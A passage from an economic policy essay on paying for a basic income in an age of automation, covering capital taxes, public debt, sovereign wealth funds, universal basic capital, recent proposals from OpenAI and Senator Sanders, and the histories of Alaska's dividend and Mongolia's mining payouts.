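| 30% | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| One third | 3.3 | 9 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | No growth needed | 2.3 |

This threshold is more useful than a multiple of AI productivity because governments already measure GDP and tax receipts. It also supports Nayebi's point about public capture. Raising the tax rate from 30% to 40% reduces the GDP growth needed to fund the floor payment from more than eightfold to 50%. At 25%, the tax doesn't cover other spending, so nothing is left for a basic income however rich the country becomes.

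That "never" is true only if other public spending keeps pace with GDP. If schools, hospitals and pensions, like the floor payment, kept only their present purchasing power, a 25% tax on capital would cover them all once GDP had grown by 85%. In a simulation by Bastani and colleagues, the government's deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output if public services stay the same size while the economy grows. If the services expand as people's demand for them rises, the deficit grows by 0.9% of output, because income has moved from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital. Automating public services faster doesn't solve the problem, since the savings go to owners of capital and the extra output raises demand for services.

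At existing tax rates, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3% that people would want. A basic income would draw on the same money, so a country that spent the gains from automation on better hospitals would have less to pay out.

Who owns the machines can reverse the result. If foreigners finance all the additional machines and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit grows by 2.9% of output, whether or not public services expand. If the government instead taxes this income where the machines are, the deficit grows by 0.8% of output when services expand and by 0.2% when they don't. The rates in the tables therefore apply only to capital income that a government can tax.

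How long GDP would take to grow to 3.3 times its current size depends on the forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Goldman Sachs predicts 7% more output over ten years, which amounts to an extra 0.68% a year. That extra growth would have to continue for about 45 years, on top of ordinary growth of 2%, to multiply GDP by 3.3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, and at that rate it would take less than five years.

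The slower forecast is less of a problem than it seems, because if the economy grew by 2.7% a year, most people would probably still have jobs and pay tax on their wages. The dangerous case is still that AI costs almost as much as the workers it replaces, because the floor payment and other spending would then need the full 46%.

### Borrowing until the growth arrives

A government might prefer to start the payment early and borrow until output catches up. Whether that is safe depends on how the interest rate on its debt compares with the growth rate of GDP. Suppose it owes 100% of GDP and the payment leaves it with a deficit of 5% of GDP each year, before interest. If GDP grows by 5% a year and interest is 2%, the debt reaches 133% of GDP after 20 years and eventually levels off at about 175%. If GDP grows by 2% and interest is 5%, the debt reaches 312% after 20 years and keeps rising faster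 and faster.

Wossnig's simulation produces the second outcome when a welfare state promises a universal income on too narrow a tax base. When taxes are adequate, the government stays solvent, and its surpluses build up into a public stake in the country's companies. The outcome depends on how much the government taxes, regardless of who owns the machines. Fast growth would make borrowing easier, but a country can't assume that interest rates would stay low during an AI boom, because companies building data centres and robots would compete with the government for the same savings.

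## Taxing the owners of machines or owning the machines

A government can get income from machines by taxing their owners every year or by becoming an owner itself. If a company earns $100 and pays all of it out, a 30% tax and a 30% shareholding both bring in $30. If the company instead spends everything on new data centres, it may owe almost no tax for years, but the government's shares gain value. If it books the profit in a low-tax country, it pays less tax, but the government still owns 30% of the whole company. Shares also carry votes, but they can become worthless.

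Sam Altman, who helped to fund the OpenResearch trial, now prefers collective ownership. He told the Atlantic on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, Asia Business Daily reports. According to the newsletter writer Weeks, he said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He suggested "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", meaning computing power or company shares.

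His company, OpenAI, had published a similar idea that month in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its proposals as early and exploratory. One is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (reprinted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the fund's first assets would come from.

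### Funds, equal claims and promises

OpenAI's proposal is a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a government fund that invests public savings. Specific laws set out how such a fund receives money and when the government may withdraw it (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Norway's fund invests oil revenue and helps pay for public services. Alaska's does the same and also pays residents a yearly dividend.

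Universal basic capital would give each person an equal claim on the returns from productive assets. In one design that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares". If profits tripled, the payments would triple without a vote in parliament. A basic income funded by a tax on capital could spread income just as evenly, but a few people would still own the machines and have reason to resist the tax.

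A windfall clause is a company's promise, made before it becomes rich, to give away part of any profit above an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. Researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020 that AI developers make this commitment. One percent of world output is now about $1.2 trillion a year, and no company has come close to making that much profit. If a company made a profit of $3 trillion and gave away half of the excess, it would hand over $900 billion, which is about $2,600 for each American or $110 for each person in the world. The clause would pay nothing if the gains from automation were spread over many moderately profitable firms.

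### How the public would get its shares

A government can acquire shares at no cost if companies donate them. OpenAI has discussed donating between 1% and 5% of itself, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, each American would get about $5 a year. The magazine Prospect suspects that companies offer such gifts to fend off regulation.

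Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, instead propose taking 1% to 5% of the shares of any firm that receives a major public research grant, public computing power or a government contract. The public would get something in return for its support, but firms that needed no support would contribute nothing.

A government can also take shares as a tax. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to shares that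 a company issues later.

Suppose a company has already given the Treasury half its shares and wants to raise $10 billion for a data centre by selling new ones. For every share it sells, it must give the Treasury another. The private owners would lose money unless the data centre added at least $20 billion to the company's value. The company could avoid this by borrowing, since the bill taxes only shares, but young companies often can't borrow much.

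Altman once suggested a slower version, which Gardels quotes. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. The fund would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28 years. If shares earn 6% a year after inflation, the levy takes about two fifths of that return, so it is still a heavy tax on capital.

A government that buys shares at the market price takes nothing from their owners, but it has to find the money elsewhere. Schena counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in which the US government took stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. The income from these stakes goes to the government and is not set aside for any particular use.

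### How large the fund would have to be

A fund that pays out more than it earns eventually runs dry. The rate it can keep up is roughly

payout rate = return after inflation − growth of the payment after inflation

If investments earn 6% and the payment grows by 2% a year, the fund can pay out 4%. Rossbach and Widerquist's basic income, with its gross cost of $4.86 trillion, would then need

$4.86 trillion ÷ 0.04 ≈ $122 trillion

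The fund would need $97 trillion at a 5% payout and $162 trillion at 3%, the rate that guides Norway's government. American households had a total net worth of roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, so a fund paying out 4% would need to equal about two thirds of that.

| Fund | Value | Value per resident | Yearly income per resident at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government stakes bought since January 2025 | $27 billion | $80 | $3 |
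| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $120 | $5 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,000 | $810 |
| Half of all listed American companies | About $35 trillion | $101,000 | $4,100 |
| Alaska's fund | $92 billion | $124,000 | $5,000 |
| Norway's fund | About $2 trillion | $360,000 | $14,000 |
| Needed for the basic income | $122 trillion | $350,000 | $14,000 |

Norway therefore already has about as much per person as the United States would need. It accumulated that wealth over about 30 years, with a great deal of oil and only 5.6 million people. If the American government saved 5% of GDP a year, or $1.6 trillion, and earned 6% after inflation, it would have $122 trillion in about 29 years. Borrowing the whole sum would add debt of nearly four times GDP, which taxpayers would still owe if share prices fell.

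Sanders's office expects the $7 trillion fund to pay every American more than $1,000 a year, because the bill allows a 5% payout. But the fund might not have enough cash, because the bill bars payouts that require it to sell shares, and American listed companies pay dividends of only a little over 1% of their value. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $240 per person. The fund could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

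While most people still earn wages and pay the 50% surtax, the net cost is $784 billion a year, which a smaller fund of about $20 trillion could cover. If nine in ten people had no other income, the net cost would be about $4.4 trillion a year and the fund would need $110 trillion. A fund large enough in 2026 would be far too small after mass automation unless its assets had risen enormously in value.

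### Buying before prices rise

A government gains more from buying shares if it buys before automation raises their price. Suppose a share costs $100 and earns $6 a year. If automation triples profits, the share earns $18 and its price rises to about $300. A government that bought early gets $18 a year for its $100, while one that waits pays about $300 for the same income, and the gain goes to whoever owned the share in between.

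Buying early doesn't guarantee a gain, though, because prices already reflect some of the profit investors expect, and a buyer in 2026 could overpay. The better argument is that the fund acts as insurance, which Korinek and Lockwood also see as an advantage of universal basic capital. If automation stalls, the fund does badly, but people still have their wages. If automation takes most jobs, profits are probably high, so the fund pays out most when people most need the money.

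A government that buys shares as insurance should buy them broadly. If the income goes mostly to the owners of chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund that held shares only in AI developers could miss most of it. OpenAI's proposal allows for this by also including firms that use AI.

A country that imports its AI has a particular reason to buy shares in foreign AI companies early. Norway's fund invests only abroad, and a British fund could do the same to recover part of the licence fees that Britain pays in Wossnig's simulation. Paying every British adult £4,800 a year would require a fund of about £6.6 trillion, more than twice Britain's GDP, if it paid out 4% a year. The income would also depend on foreign governments not taxing it away or seizing it.

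### Claims that people can sell

Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate universal basic capital, because otherwise it would stop reducing inequality. A claim that pays $16,000 a year might be worth $400,000. Someone with debts or a sick child might accept much less for it, and a wealthy buyer could acquire hundreds of these claims. The public would then have to fund another payment for people who had sold their claims.

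Shares given to citizens may not stay widely held. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, often because they needed the money. A small group ended up owning the most valuable companies. In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Native land claims partly with shares in new corporations, but it limited the holders' right to sell them.

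A ban on sales would prevent people from using the $400,000 to start a business or buy a house. It would also have to cover loans, because anyone who took $50,000 from a lender today in return for the next 20 years of payments would in effect be selling their claim.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) lists "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of computing time, among Altman's ideas. Most people would want to sell their share to buy food, and the price they got would depend on whether chips stayed scarce.

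### Who would control the shares

Norway limits its fund to a tenth of the voting shares in any company, which keeps it out of most business decisions. An American fund of $122 trillion could not stay out of them, because it would be the largest owner of almost everything.

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the shares and put directors on company boards. Those directors could promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals even against the company's financial interests. This would give the public a say over AI that a tax can't provide, but if a board delayed a profitable product to protect jobs, everyone's payment would shrink.

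Government ownership also tempts regulators to be lenient, since they would know that blocking a dangerous AI system would cut every voter's income. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same kind of conflict over a stake of only 5%.

Letting people choose their own fund managers could spread the power. The economist John Roemer proposed in 1994 that every adult receive coupons that could be invested in competing mutual funds but not exchanged for cash. Managers would answer to millions of investors instead of one commission, although few people might pay attention to how their fund voted.

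Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital could reduce capital flight by making high taxes on capital unnecessary. That is plausible if the government buys the shares, but an owner about to lose half a company has more reason to leave than one who faces a higher tax bill. A design they cite would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its head office.

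### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska has paid citizens from public assets for longer than anywhere else. Its constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund and protects the principal. The legislature can spend the realized earnings by simple majority. APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages the fund, reports that the fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June.

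Until 2016 a formula linked to the fund's earnings set the dividend. Then oil revenue fell, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The veto cut the transfer from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, and each eligible resident got $1,022 (*Wielechowski v. State*, 2017). One current and two former state senators sued and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend has to go through the ordinary budget process, in which the governor can veto it (Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*).

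The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it and have set the amount each year since. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that they have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. For 2026 it is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division. The formula would have paid more than $3,650, according to *First the House budget had no PFD* (Sabbatini, 2026). Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full formula amount in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time.

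The fund has done well, but dividends get only a small share of the money because the state depends on it. APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts the yearly withdrawal at about $4 billion, more than 66% of the state's general revenue. The 2026 dividend takes about a fifth of the withdrawal, and the rest pays for schools, health care and other services.

Alaska has no state income tax, so it covers part of its budget by paying a smaller dividend than its formula sets. A family of four receives about $9,800 less as a result, whether it earns $30,000 or $300,000. An income tax that raised the same sum would take more from the richer family. A country that paid a basic income from a fund would also have to choose between cutting the payment and taxing income whenever money was short.

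Even the withdrawals may be too high. Alaska's law caps them at 5% of the fund's average value, and the fund can sustain that rate only if its returns average 5% plus inflation. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* describes a five-year period when they did not.

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the main parties competed to promise citizens cash from the country's mines. The government set up a Human Development Fund in 2009 and by 2011 was paying every citizen 21,000 tögrög a month, about $17. But the new mines were not yet earning enough to cover the payments, so the fund borrowed against future mining income. The payments stopped in mid-2012, and the government returned to a benefit for children. Alaska saved for several years before it began its dividend. It has often cut the payment but has never missed a year.

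### Voters without wages

These payments shrank or ended at a time when most recipients could still earn a living and some could strike. If machines did all the work, recipients would have no labour to withhold, which would make Acemoglu's worry about their political power more serious. A government funded by a few owners or by its own machines would also need ordinary citizens' cooperation much less than one funded by their taxes.

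The usual reply is that a programme's recipients can protect it by voting if there are enough of them. American pensioners can't strike either, but in 2005 President George W. Bush, who had just won re-election, could not get Congress to vote on his plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts. A basic income would have several times as many recipients as Social Security.

Alaska and Iran weaken this reply, since nearly everyone there received the money and the payment still shrank. Many Alaskan voters wanted schools and roads as well as a dividend, and they did not want an income tax. In Iran, inflation cut the payment's value without a vote. Social Security avoids both problems because its benefits rise with prices and go out each month without a new vote. Its recipients also feel they have earned their pensions by paying in, and their working children have an interest in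 keeping the system going. People who had never held a job would not feel they had earned a basic income in this way, and in a fully automated society no recipient would have working children to support the system.

Social Security's retirement reserve is likely to run out in the early 2030s, and benefits would then fall by a fifth or more unless Congress acts. If pensioners prevent the cut, that will be good evidence that voters without jobs can protect their income, at least while other people are still earning.

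Universal basic capital might give recipients a stronger legal position. The Alaskans who sued over their dividend in 2016 lost because it depended on the yearly budget. A person who owned a share outright could go to court if the government took it, although a government short of money could still tax the income from it.
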